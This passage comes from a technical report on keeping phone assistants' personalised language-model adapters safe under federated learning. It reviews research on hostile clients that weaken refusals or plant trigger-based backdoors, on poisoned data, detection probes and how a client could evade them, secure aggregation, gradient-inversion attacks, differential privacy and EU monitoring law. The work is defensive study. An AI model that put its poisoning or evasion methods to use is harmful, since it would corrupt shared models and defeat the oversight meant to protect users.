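where the simulation has fixed a and c, and s is the estimated probability that the update is hostile. The server uses these estimates to reduce the weight of suspicious clients in the average. In the most successful version, a client's weight is multiplied by (1 − ρ)⁷, where ρ is the share of its local training steps that the probe flags. A client flagged on half of its steps keeps less than 1% of its normal weight.

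The experiments used the same kinds of data as Ye and colleagues did, and again had ten clients, three of them hostile. The table gives the share of answers that MD-Judge labelled safe.

| Work | Model | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, best older defence | Attack, new defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 66% | 26% | 28% | 84% (realignment) |
| Tao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 15% | 21% | 77% (probe) |
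| Tao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 44% | 67% | 97% (probe) |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe restored the score to about its level without an attack. The older defences did very badly there, which seems to confirm the earlier finding, although on Qwen the best of them recovered nearly half of the loss.

The two papers' results can both be true of the same updates, even though they appear to disagree about whether hostile updates can be recognised. The older defences have to identify the attackers by comparing unlabelled updates with one another, whereas the probe is trained on labelled updates and can learn to detect a small difference that overall similarity hides.

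The labels are also the probe's main weakness. Tao and colleagues excluded the examples used in the federated run, but the probe's training data came from the same four datasets. Their results therefore show only that the probe recognises familiar attacks among familiar honest clients. The detectors of harmful adapters described earlier also did very well on familiar cases, and some failed completely on new ones. A different base model also needs a new probe.

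The probe also works only if clients start from the same random numbers as the simulation. The reason is LoRA's random starting matrix A. If G is the gradient for the full weight matrix and η the learning rate, the first step of ordinary gradient descent changes B by

−η G Aᵀ

Two clients could learn the same thing, and so have the same G, yet get quite different numbers in B because their A matrices differ. A probe trained with one A would then be applied to numbers that mean something else. Tao and colleagues say a shared starting point may be difficult to guarantee in practice. A manufacturer that ships the starting adapter should find this easier, at least on phones that run its code unchanged.

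Even with the same start, the nature of the updates changes as the shared model learns, and the probe becomes less reliable. Two versions of the defence therefore stop revising a client's weight after 20 rounds. A client that behaved well until then and later turned hostile would keep its favourable weight.

The most successful version avoids this problem by having each client train a second adapter, used only for detection, at a constant learning rate. The server applies the probe to this second adapter and averages the main one. But the client produces both, so a hostile client could presumably train the second adapter on harmless data. The hostile clients in the experiments didn't try this. The version that checks the final update each client submits scored 66% instead of 77% on Llama, and 57% instead of 97% on Qwen, which is worse than the best older defence. The headline result therefore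 depends on hostile clients running the detection code honestly, which would require attestation on a phone.

### Updates that agree too closely

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for attackers without labelled examples. It studies backdoors, where several hostile clients train the model to respond to the same trigger in the same way. Because these clients share one narrow goal, their updates should be more alike than those of honest clients.

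In each round, the server computes the cosine similarity for every pair of clients and links the pairs that score above 0.8. It then describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest of the network. A clustering program uses these numbers to look for a group containing more than half of the clients, and the server ignores the clients outside it.

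In one task, the trigger made a Llama model give rude answers. With four hostile clients out of ten, FedGraph caught 95.5% of hostile updates and wrongly flagged 2.3% of honest ones. Two older defences caught 16% and 23% of hostile updates and flagged about half of the honest ones, so they removed honest clients at a higher rate than hostile ones.

The experiments on harmful requests, which used a version of Llama 2 that already had safety training, are closer to the manufacturer's concern. With plain averaging, the attacked model complied with 40–57% of harmful requests, and in most cases the trigger made little difference. The hostile clients had meant to make the model comply only when the trigger was present, but they weakened its refusals in general. With FedGraph, compliance was at most 1% without the trigger and ranged from 1% to 21% with it, depending on the attack. The paper's abstract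 reports success rates consistently below 10%, but several rates in its results are higher, including this 21%.

Ye and colleagues found no cluster of hostile clients, probably because their attackers used a wide variety of harmful requests, whereas FedGraph's attackers all taught the same response to the same trigger. FedGraph may therefore work better against coordinated backdoors than against a general attack on refusals.

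The defense is also much weaker against a lone attacker, because there are no other attackers whose updates agree with the hostile one. With one hostile client out of ten, it caught only 30–40% of hostile updates and wrongly flagged about 12% of honest ones. Chen and colleagues point out that a lone attacker also achieves less. With one attacker and plain averaging, the backdoor worked about 10% of the time on average, although one type of trigger reached 37%.

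Updates from honest phones may also resemble one another. A small group of owners who write in the same minority language could be mistaken for attackers working together. FedGraph's false alarms rose only to 5% when the clients' data differed most, but the researchers varied the length of the texts, not their language or subject. They expect a few dozen to a few hundred institutions to take part, not phones. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of clients, from 45 for ten clients to about 500,000 for a thousand, so a phone system would have to compare only the clients selected for each round.

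Hostile clients can add refusals as well as remove them. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, these clients trained on refusals of requests about a chosen group, such as lawyers or members of one political party, and the combined model began refusing such requests. A test that only counts failures to refuse would not detect this.

*When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the danger can also come from a dishonest server, which can plant hidden advertising in the combined model before sending it to clients.

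### Harmful data on honest phones

All these defences are designed to guard against misbehaving clients. But a phone that follows the training protocol exactly can still train on bad data, for instance because its owner saved text from an unreliable website.

In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) simulated ten honest clients whose data contained a few examples planted by an outsider to create a backdoor. When 2% of every client's data carried the backdoor's trigger, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time. At 10%, it usually worked about 95% of the time, with little loss of accuracy on normal questions.

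Two of the three defences tested, including Krum, kept the backdoor's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had planted data. Once most clients had some, all three failed. The defences look for unusual updates, so one would expect them to fail when most updates are affected. Removing the affected clients wouldn't help much either, since almost all of their data are good.

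The alternative is to clean the data on each phone. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method to counter what it calls unintended data poisoning, where clients train on toxic or unsafe text without realising that it could damage the shared model. Its examples include debugging vulnerable code, discussing a sensitive political subject, and writing heated personal emails.

The phone checks its training data with a small classifier called a guardian. To make it, the researchers scored about 14,000 prompts with Llama Guard 3-8B, which is too large for most phones, and then trained MobileBERT, a 25-million-parameter model, to reproduce those scores. They also trained it on correct labels, because Llama Guard sometimes misses unsafe text. At 16 bits per weight, the guardian would take about 50 megabytes, compared with 440 for the smallest version of Llama Guard described earlier.

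When the guardian flags a prompt, the phone doesn't discard the example. It turns it into a lesson in refusing:

1. The phone keeps the harmful prompt.
2. It makes a standard refusal the preferred answer.
3. It makes the original harmful answer the rejected one.
4. It trains on the pair with direct preference optimization.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They divided about 16,000 examples, 40% of them harmful, among ten clients, and two clients trained in each of 100 rounds.

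| Measure | Original model | Mixed data, no filter | Mixed data, FedDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests that succeeded | 10.8% | 30.8% | 14.0% |
| Fixed jailbreak prompts that succeeded | 83.6% | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive jailbreaks that succeeded | 67.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% |
| Unsafe requests answered in full | 24.0% | 44.0% | 25.0% |
| Safe requests answered in full | 92.8% | 97.2% | 94.4% |
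| Truthfulness test | 46.9% | 33.9% | 38.9% |
| General knowledge test | 59.6% | 57.9% | 59.1% |
| School maths test | 60.7% | 53.5% | 55.4% |

On direct requests, FedDetox undid most of the damage without making the model refuse safe requests more often than the original did. Most jailbreaks still worked even with FedDetox. The original model was already so easy to jailbreak that unfiltered training slightly improved its resistance to the fixed prompts. FedDetox only partly restored truthfulness. Training on the clean examples alone gave 45.8% on the truthfulness test, about seven points more than FedDetox.

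When the phones replaced flagged examples with refusals, 14.0% of direct harmful requests succeeded, compared with 25.6% when they discarded those examples. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that a model needs training examples of what to refuse. The guardian may also have missed some harmful examples, and the added refusals may have offset their effect. Either explanation is a reason for the overnight assistant to replace harmful records instead of dropping them.

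Replacement makes false alarms more harmful, because each one teaches the model to refuse a harmless request. A crime novelist's phone might produce dozens of false alarms in a week. The guardian also scores only the prompt, so it would pass a harmful answer paired with an innocent question.

### Is 40% a realistic share?

A 40% share of harmful records seems unrealistic for ordinary phones. If the assistant collected 40 records a day, an average of 16 per owner would have to be harmful.

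The kind of data is a bigger problem than the amount. FedDetox produced some of its harmful examples by swapping the labels in a public dataset of human preferences, so that training favoured the answer people had rejected. An angry email might teach the assistant to write angrily, but it doesn't pair a dangerous request with a helpful answer and mark that answer as the better one. Swapped labels are closer to what a hostile client would submit. FedDetox therefore shows that a small filter can cope with a large amount of plainly harmful training data, but it is weak evidence about how much damage well-meaning owners would do without a filter.

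A lower share wouldn't necessarily be safe. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, 2% was enough, though every planted example taught the same simple rule, and accidental data would not. Owners can also weaken refusals with data that no toxicity filter would flag, such as their corrections of silly refusals. The trial on volunteers' messages, suggested earlier for hardening, could also test the filter.

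### From ten clients to millions of phones

Nearly all of these results come from simulations with ten clients, up to half of them hostile. If ten million phones took part, a 30% share would mean three million hostile phones.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that some attack papers assume unrealistically large shares of compromised clients. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which trains its Android keyboard with federated learning. The paper puts the practical limit at about 0.1% of clients for an attacker who can only plant data on phones, and 0.01% for one who breaks into phones and writes the model updates directly. For a keyboard with a billion installations, the 25% that some attack papers assume would mean 250 million phones, and anyone who controlled that many could make more money by stealing passwords than by corrupting the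 keyboard's model.

They then tested attacks at the smaller shares, on image and purchase classifiers with thousands of clients. With plain averaging, planted data on 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 81.4%. Updates that an attacker wrote directly lowered it to 73.4% with just 0.01% of clients, so plain averaging is not safe against someone who can alter a phone's software. Simple defences prevented most of this loss. In one, the server shortens any update longer than a threshold τ by multiplying it by τ/‖update‖. With defences of this kind, attacks by as many as 1% of clients usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

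These results are reassuring about hostile phones, but they may not hold for attacks on a language model's refusals. The attacks tested were meant to lower accuracy on everything, which honest phones' updates constantly counteract. An attack on refusals is narrower, and if honest phones have few refusals in their data, their updates would do little to counteract it. Even a weak attack's effect might then add up over hundreds of rounds. None of the language model experiments described here tested a case where as few as 0.1% of participants were hostile.

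Having more phones doesn't give this protection against harmful data on honest phones. A thousand attackers matter less among ten million phones than among ten thousand, but if 2% of the data on every phone is harmful, 2% of the pooled data is harmful however many phones take part. An outsider who gets a message or a web page onto many people's phones doesn't need to control any of them, so the 0.1% limit doesn't apply. A simulation with ten clients may be a fair guide to this risk if it uses the right share of harmful data. But the manufacturer doesn't know that share, and it has promised not to read the messages it would need to estimate it.

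## What secure aggregation and differential privacy let a developer learn

The manufacturer can keep that promise and still learn much about its users' phones as a group. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of what the phones send. Differential privacy adds enough randomness that the result reveals little about any one person. With either technique, the manufacturer could learn that 2% of personal adapters fail a refusal test. Neither is meant to reveal which adapters failed, and differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how well any test can identify them.

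### Masks that cancel

In the earlier example of federated averaging, three phones trained on 100, 100 and 200 examples and changed one weight by +0.02, −0.04 and +0.04. Each phone can multiply its change by its number of examples, which gives 2, −4 and 8. The server needs only the total, 6, which it divides by the 400 examples to get the average change of 0.015.

In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) show how the server can get this total without seeing the three numbers. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 120 becomes 20 and −128 becomes 72.

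| Phone | Its number | Mask of 1 and 2 | Mask of 1 and 3 | Mask of 2 and 3 | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +37 | +81 | | 20 |
| 2 | −4 | −37 | | +55 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | | −81 | −55 | 72 |

The server adds 20, 14 and 72 to get 106, which wraps around to 6. The masks cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. Each of the three numbers looks random on its own.

Phones often lose their connection partway through. If phone 3 disappeared, its paired masks would not cancel out, and the total would be wrong. Each phone therefore splits its secrets into shares and gives them to the other phones, which can together help the server remove a missing phone's masks. But if phone 3 were only slow and its masked value of 72 arrived late, the server could subtract the masks and recover the original 8. To prevent this, each phone also adds a private mask. The other phones help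 the server remove either a phone's private mask or its paired masks, but never both.

The protocol works even if a third of the phones drop out. With about a thousand phones and a million numbers per update, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. According to *DisAgg* (2026), a later version called SecAgg+ handles larger groups by having each phone share masks with only a few others.

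Secure aggregation still requires some trust in the server because the phones exchange keys through it. A server that impersonated other phones during the exchange could unmask a phone's update. Bonawitz and colleagues accept this risk because phones have no other practical way to identify each other.

### What an update gives away

Masking updates is worthwhile because they can reveal the data used to compute them. A simple keyboard model may have a weight for each word that changes only when the owner types that word, so anyone who reads the update can tell which words the owner typed. With secure aggregation, the server learns only that someone in the group typed each word.

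Gradients from larger models can reveal whole passages of text. In an attention layer, the gradient's columns are combinations of the vectors that represent the input text. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) recovers the words by adjusting trial vectors until they fit those combinations. The attack reconstructed encyclopedia text from the gradients of Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough for some phones, and still got ROUGE-1 scores above 70% after a small amount of random noise was added. It works for a server that follows the training protocol and only studies what it receives.

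LoRA updates contain fewer numbers than full-model updates, which makes it harder to reconstruct the owner's text from them. An earlier attack worked on them only if the text had no more tokens than the adapter's rank, which is usually between 1 and 64. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gets around this limit by having a dishonest server send out an altered base model and adapter. These make each column of the gradient for the adapter's B matrix encode mostly one token of the text. An honest manufacturer wouldn't do this, but few owners could check whether theirs had.

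Adding updates together protects privacy only if enough of them are combined. *SOMP* (2026) recovers text from gradients that combine several samples, so a sum of updates from a few phones may not hide much.

### Nothing left to inspect

The masks also hide attacks. If phone 3 sends 40 instead of 8, the server receives 4 instead of 72, which looks just as random. The total becomes 38 and the weight rises by 0.095. The server may notice that the change is large, but it can't tell which phone caused it.

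Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues pointed out this conflict early on in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), writing that secure aggregation "provably prevents anyone from auditing participants' data or updates". In their attack, the attacker's phone trains a model with a backdoor and exaggerates its difference from the shared model, so that averaging it with the other phones' updates leaves roughly the attacker's model. One phone in one round was enough to make the backdoor work every time. For a word predictor with 80,000 participants, eight attackers using this method made the backdoor work half the time, while attackers who could only plant data needed 400 participants to do the same.

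Later papers describe the problem in similar terms. *Meta Federated Learning* (Aramoon, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls secure aggregation a "double edged sword". *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and can't stop clients from submitting adversarial updates.

How much the manufacturer loses by not seeing individual updates depends on how well it could have inspected them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained their hostile models to resemble honest ones, and the models evaded fairly sophisticated detectors that could see every update. The six older defences that Ye and colleagues tried barely improved safety, so the manufacturer would lose little by giving them up. It would lose more by giving up Safe-FedLLM's probe, which needs each phone's update and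 did well on familiar attacks. The manufacturer can still test and realign the combined model.

### Sums over small groups

One compromise is to show the server separate sums for small groups of users. In *SAFELearning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 1,000 simulated users into 27 groups of about 37. The server sees only the leading digits of each group's total. If it saw only the hundreds, for example, honest totals of 34 and 61 would both appear as 0, while a group containing an attacker's update scaled up to 3,100 would stand out. The server then replaces the unusual group's total with the current shared model. Users don't know which group they are in, so attackers can't spread themselves evenly across the groups.

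On an image classifier, this method caught nearly all attackers who attacked late in training, usually without false alarms. But when attackers outnumbered the groups, the server discarded most groups and training stalled.

The users give up some privacy, because a total over 37 people reveals more than a total over 1,000. Zhang and colleagues argue that the leading digits reveal no more than the shared model does, but their argument compares average bounds and is weaker than a differential privacy guarantee. Honest users also lose their contribution whenever someone else in their group attacks.

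The method also assumes that attackers must exaggerate their updates. Aramoon and colleagues, who also use group sums, argue that anomalies are easier to detect in them because they vary less than individual updates. But grouping also dilutes a hostile update. If honest updates vary independently, an average over 37 of them varies about six times less than a single update, while one hostile update has 37 times less effect on it. An attacker who doesn't exaggerate is therefore about six times harder to detect in a group. The hostile clients in Ye and colleagues' work trained on harmful examples in the ordinary way, so checking group sums would probably not reveal them.

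### Checks inside enclaves

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) keeps the individual updates but makes them readable only inside enclaves. An enclave on the server receives every client's model and sends them all to enclaves on the clients. Each client's enclave runs the models on that client's own data, compares the activity in every layer with that of the shared model, and votes on which models look suspicious. The server's enclave combines the votes, removes the models judged suspicious and averages the rest.

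In tests with 20 clients, nine of them hostile, CrowdGuard correctly classified every model as hostile or honest. It did equally well with 100 clients, 49 of them hostile. The only exception was the first round of training from a random start, when it accepted every model, but the backdoor attack failed. Checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds in an enclave and 18.1 seconds outside one.

These results come from small image classifiers, and the design suits hospitals or companies better than phones because phone enclaves can't hold the assistant. Clients must also trust one another's hardware with their models, and Rieger and colleagues do not address attacks that extract data or keys from enclaves. Most clients must be honest, because a hostile client can control its own enclave's vote by feeding it misleading data.

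### Proofs that an update is small

Cryptographic proofs can reveal less than group sums do, and they need no enclave. In RoFL (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021), each client commits to its update and proves that the update's size is within a limit B. Because the commitments can be added together, the server can check that the total it receives matches the updates covered by the proofs. The server learns nothing about any single update except that it is within the limit.

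Limiting the size of each client's update stops attacks that depend on inflating it. Without a limit, one client could plant a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 in a digit classifier or by 100 in a photo classifier. A size limit prevented both attacks. As long as the backdoor targeted common inputs, such as ordinary sevens, the limit also largely stopped a client that attacked in every round, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

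The limit worked much less well for rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style. Few honest clients have such examples to correct the error. Refusals may have the same problem, so size limits could be least effective where the manufacturer most needs them.

Several later systems make such proofs more practical. Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), in *Armadillo*, compare them:

- EIFFeL can check almost any rule about an update, but each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients.
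- RoFL has to abandon the round if it detects a cheating client.
- ACORN-robust removes cheating clients and continues, but needs 9 to 13 rounds of messages for 1,000 clients.
- Armadillo does the same in three rounds, with about 1.6 times as much computing on each client.

Armadillo's privacy guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol. The proofs can also require a lot of data. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses a commitment for every number in the update. At 32 bytes per commitment, an adapter with 17.4 million numbers would need about 560 megabytes of commitments.

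Other designs check more than size. In *ByzSFL* (2025), each client proves that it correctly calculated its update's weight, which depends partly on the update's direction. This check may not help much with refusals, since Ye and colleagues found honest and hostile updates pointing in similar directions. *SLVR* (2025) uses secure computation to measure a hidden update's accuracy on other clients' data. In principle, it could score refusals instead, but running a language model under secure computation is still very slow.

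### The limit on finding one phone

Even a sum over many phones can reveal something about one of them, for example if only one owner uses a particular word. Differential privacy limits this. Let M be the randomised process that turns all the phones' data into what the manufacturer receives. Let D and D′ be two versions of the data that differ only in what one user contributed. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

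P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The guarantee is user-level because D and D′ may differ in everything the user contributed, not just in one message. A small ε means the user's data barely change the result, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. In federated learning, the server usually limits each update to a maximum length and adds random noise to the total.

Suppose the manufacturer wants to use the result to flag one phone if its adapter is unsafe. Whatever test it uses, some results will lead it to flag the phone, and S can be the set of those results. Let D be the data if the phone's adapter is unsafe and D′ the data if it is safe. P(M(D) ∈ S) is then the test's true positive rate (TPR), and P(M(D′) ∈ S) is its false positive rate (FPR). The definition becomes

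TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The same reasoning applied to the results that don't flag the phone gives

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) shows that these limits on the two kinds of error are equivalent to differential privacy. They hold regardless of computing power or outside knowledge. The table gives the largest share of unsafe adapters that any test could catch at a 1% false-alarm rate when δ is negligible.

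| ε | e^ε | Most unsafe adapters a test can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% |
| 5 | 148 | 99% |

Suppose 20,000 of a million phones have unsafe adapters. At ε = 1, a test with 1% false alarms would flag at most about 540 of them, along with 9,800 phones that are fine. At ε = 5, the privacy guarantee barely limits detection, so it gives owners little protection. Detecting one person's unsafe adapter is the kind of inference differential privacy exists to prevent, so a better algorithm can't provide both reliable detection and strong privacy.

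Repeated reports weaken the protection. Kairouz and colleagues restate the rule that k reports at ε each can add up to kε. Four nightly reports at ε = 1 could therefore raise the limit from 2.7% to 55%. To limit this, the manufacturer could ask each phone to report on only one random night a month.

Outsiders can also use the limit to check a company's privacy claims. If a company claims ε = 1 and someone reliably catches 10% of unsafe adapters with a 1% false alarm rate, the claim is false. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) describes this use of the limit.

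Differential privacy also offers some protection against attacks, because it limits each phone's influence on the shared model. At ε = 1 and negligible δ, one hostile phone can make the shared model at most 2.7 times as likely to lose its refusals. For 20 hostile phones working together, that limit rises to e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is no protection. In the comparison by Rieger and colleagues, where nine of 20 clients were hostile, a defence based on differential privacy left the backdoor working 80% of the time and cut ordinary accuracy from 62% to 51%.

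The guarantee also depends on every phone's update staying within the maximum length, which a server that sees only sums can't check directly. *PRECAD* (2021) has two servers jointly check the length of each hidden update. This works only if the servers don't collude, and Ma and colleagues doubt that a company could realistically arrange for independent servers.

### Estimating how many adapters fail

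The manufacturer can still estimate how many phones fail the refusal test. Suppose a million phones each run the test and report the result by randomized response, giving the true result with probability e/(1 + e), or 73.1%, and the opposite result otherwise. A phone that failed is then 2.7 times as likely to report a failure as one that passed, so ε = 1.

If p is the true share of phones that failed, the expected share reporting a failure is

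q = 0.269 + 0.462p

The manufacturer can observe q and solve for p. If 2% of phones failed, about 278,200 would report a failure, compared with 268,900 if none had. The random replies give the estimate of p a standard error of

√(q(1 − q)/n) / 0.462

With a million phones, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, so the estimate will be within about 0.2 points of the truth 95% of the time. But only about 5% of the phones that report a failure really failed, so one phone's report is weak evidence about its owner.

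This is accurate enough to guide decisions about training. The manufacturer could send a new training recipe to half the phones and would probably notice if it raised the failure rate from 2% to 2.5%. It could then withdraw the recipe from everyone without learning which phones failed.

The method is less useful for small groups. With 10,000 phones, the margin of error grows to 1.9 points, about as large as the failure rate. The manufacturer might therefore miss a problem that affects only speakers of one minority language.

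Secure aggregation can make the estimate much more precise. Each phone submits 1 if it failed and 0 if it passed, and the phones or an enclave add noise once to the total instead of to every reply. At ε = 1, the noise would usually change the count by no more than three phones. Even if the manufacturer had to split the million phones into 100 groups and add noise to each group's total, the error in the overall count would usually be under 30 phones. But owners have to trust the aggregation protocol or the enclave, whereas with randomized response the phone adds the noise before anything leaves it.

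Companies already use related methods to collect usage statistics privately. Apple has polled phones to learn whether a particular phrase was recently used in Genmoji, its custom-emoji feature. Only phones whose owners share analytics take part, and they add noise to their replies. Google's recording app uses the enclave system described earlier. Anthropic's Clio uses a language model to group conversations by topic and drops groups that are too small. It relies on rules like this instead of a formal differential privacy guarantee, and it works on conversations already on the company's servers. Personal adapters would need something closer to Apple's approach, because the manufacturer has no conversations to group.

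### Phones that lie

All these estimates assume that phones report honestly. Randomized response makes lies more damaging, because the manufacturer corrects for random errors that a lying phone doesn't make. Suppose 2% of phones fail, and half of those belong to owners who removed the safeguards and set their phones to always report a pass. Without randomized response, the manufacturer would see a failure rate of 1%. With randomized response at ε = 1, it would estimate about 0.4%.

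With secure aggregation, a phone could distort a count more by submitting 5,000 instead of 0 or 1. The proofs that limit an update's size can also prevent this. In a system like Armadillo, a hostile phone can still submit a false 0 or 1, but that changes the count by at most one. A size limit is therefore much more useful for a yes-or-no report than for an adapter, where a small update can still be harmful.

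Neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy lets a developer verify that a phone that submits 0 passed the test. Attestation would help on phones with intact hardware protection, but it matters less for accidental drift, because the phone's owner has no reason to falsify the result.

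## Privacy law and the duty to monitor

Privacy law requires a manufacturer that trains assistants on people's phones to collect as little personal data as possible. Newer AI laws require some developers to monitor how their systems behave after release and to report serious incidents. A developer with both duties may have to keep track of adapters that it has good legal reasons not to collect. As of December 2026, few manufacturers face the full conflict, because most of the monitoring duties either haven't started or don't apply to ordinary phone assistants.

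### Collecting adapters under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. It also requires data protection by design, which means building such limits into a product from the start. Training the model on the user's phone is an obvious way to meet both requirements.

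If the manufacturer asked every phone to upload its adapter for safety testing, it would have to comply with the GDPR if the adapters were personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person. The most direct guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of anyone extracting personal data about the people in its training data, using any means they are reasonably likely to use. One of its examples of a model that fails this test is a generative model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic their voice. An adapter trained to write like the phone's owner is very similar, so the manufacturer should assume that it is personal data. It may also contain personal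 data about everyone who writes to the owner.

The manufacturer would then need a legal basis for collecting adapters. It might claim a legitimate interest, for which the EDPB describes three tests:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Finding unsafe adapters would probably qualify.
2. The company must have no less intrusive way to pursue it. This is harder to show, because phones can test their own adapters and report the results as private statistics.
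3. The interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's. Their reasonable expectations count here, and owners who enabled a feature because their data would stay on the phone wouldn't expect an upload.

So the better the substitutes for inspection become, the harder it is to justify inspection itself.

Sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexuality, make collection harder still. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. A few months of anyone's messages will almost certainly include something sensitive, and nobody can separate it from the rest in an adapter's weights. The owner could explicitly consent for themselves, but not for a friend who wrote to them about an illness.

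The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July, makes an exception that lets developers process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They can do this only if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, wouldn't work. They must also keep the data from other parties and delete it afterwards. The regulation has no similar exception for testing refusals.

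Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a company generally needs consent to read information stored on someone's phone, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person requested. This may apply even to a test score. Asking for consent can bias the results, because owners who removed the safeguards on purpose would have a reason to decline. If 60% of owners agree and 2% of their adapters fail, while 6% fail among those who decline, the true failure rate is 3.6% but the manufacturer would measure 2%.

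### What regulators have written about federated learning

Bürgler's *Federated Learning* (2025) discusses the technique as a GDPR-friendly alternative to central training. Regulators are more cautious in a report also titled *Federated Learning* (2025), by Spain's data protection agency and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions. The report, which isn't a formal policy position, accepts that sending updates instead of raw data helps with data minimisation, but warns developers not to assume that updates or finished models are anonymous. Local models may memorise personal data, and whether particular weights count as personal data must be assessed case by case.

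The report also says that leaving the data on the device doesn't exempt a developer from data protection law. Local training still needs a legal basis, transparency and good security. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities should cover the phone's owner, but the regulation's preamble says it doesn't extend to companies that provide the means for the processing.

On safety, the EDPS acknowledges that data quality is harder to check when a developer can't compare or combine the sources. It suggests that developers can usually deal with poisoned data by looking for unusual updates, and separately recommends secure aggregation to protect those updates. The two recommendations conflict, and the first looks too optimistic for language models because such defences helped little in the experiments by Ye and colleagues.

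### Which monitoring duties apply now

The main monitoring duties come from the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In the AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops a system and releases it under their own name.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, new bans in Article 5 | Providers of systems that can generate sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | Have adequate safeguards and correct reported misuse | 2 December 2026 |
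| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

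High-risk systems include those used for hiring or education and those that serve as safety components of regulated products. A general phone assistant normally falls outside both groups. The European Union's amendments exclude systems used only for convenience or user assistance from the definition of a safety component, if their failure wouldn't endanger anyone. But marketing could change the assistant's status. *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, from the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that a provider's product positioning matters if it effectively promotes high-risk uses.

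The monitoring duty would apply, for example, if the manufacturer sold a version of the assistant for ranking job applicants, which is a high-risk use, and that version learned each night from a recruiter's decisions. Those decisions might gradually teach the adapter to favour men, and the manufacturer would be unable to examine the adapter.

The duty, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), requires the provider to actively collect relevant data on performance, but deployers (the organisations using the system) may supply the data, and the effort should be proportionate to the technology and the risk. The wording does not require the provider to hold the weights or the recruiter's messages. Each phone could run a fixed set of invented job applications through its adapter and report how the rankings differed between men and women.

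A private total might not be enough, because the data must allow the provider to evaluate whether its systems continue to comply. If 10,000 recruiters each have a different adapter, a regulator could treat the adapters as one system with an average failure rate or as 10,000 systems that each have to comply. Differential privacy can let the provider estimate the average failure rate, but it limits what the provider can learn about any one adapter.

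The Commission has not yet published guidance on monitoring plans and has until 2 September 2027 to do so. Only one of the Act's harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

The new bans in Article 5 already matter for an ordinary assistant if it can generate or edit images. A provider breaks the rule if prohibited images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get them without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Turning on a built-in personalization feature is arguably not such a modification, so the manufacturer would have a weak excuse if personalization removed the assistant's refusals. According to the preamble to the amendments, providers that keep effective control of a system, for instance through a website,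 should monitor it more, and judgments about corrections should take into account how the system is distributed. A manufacturer that can update a phone but can't see its adapter falls between full control and none. It would be safer relying on an image filter that the nightly training can't change.

### Changes approved in advance

A provider of a high-risk system has to assess it against the Act's requirements before release, and again after any "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If every nightly update counted as a substantial modification, the provider would have to reassess the recruiting assistant every day.

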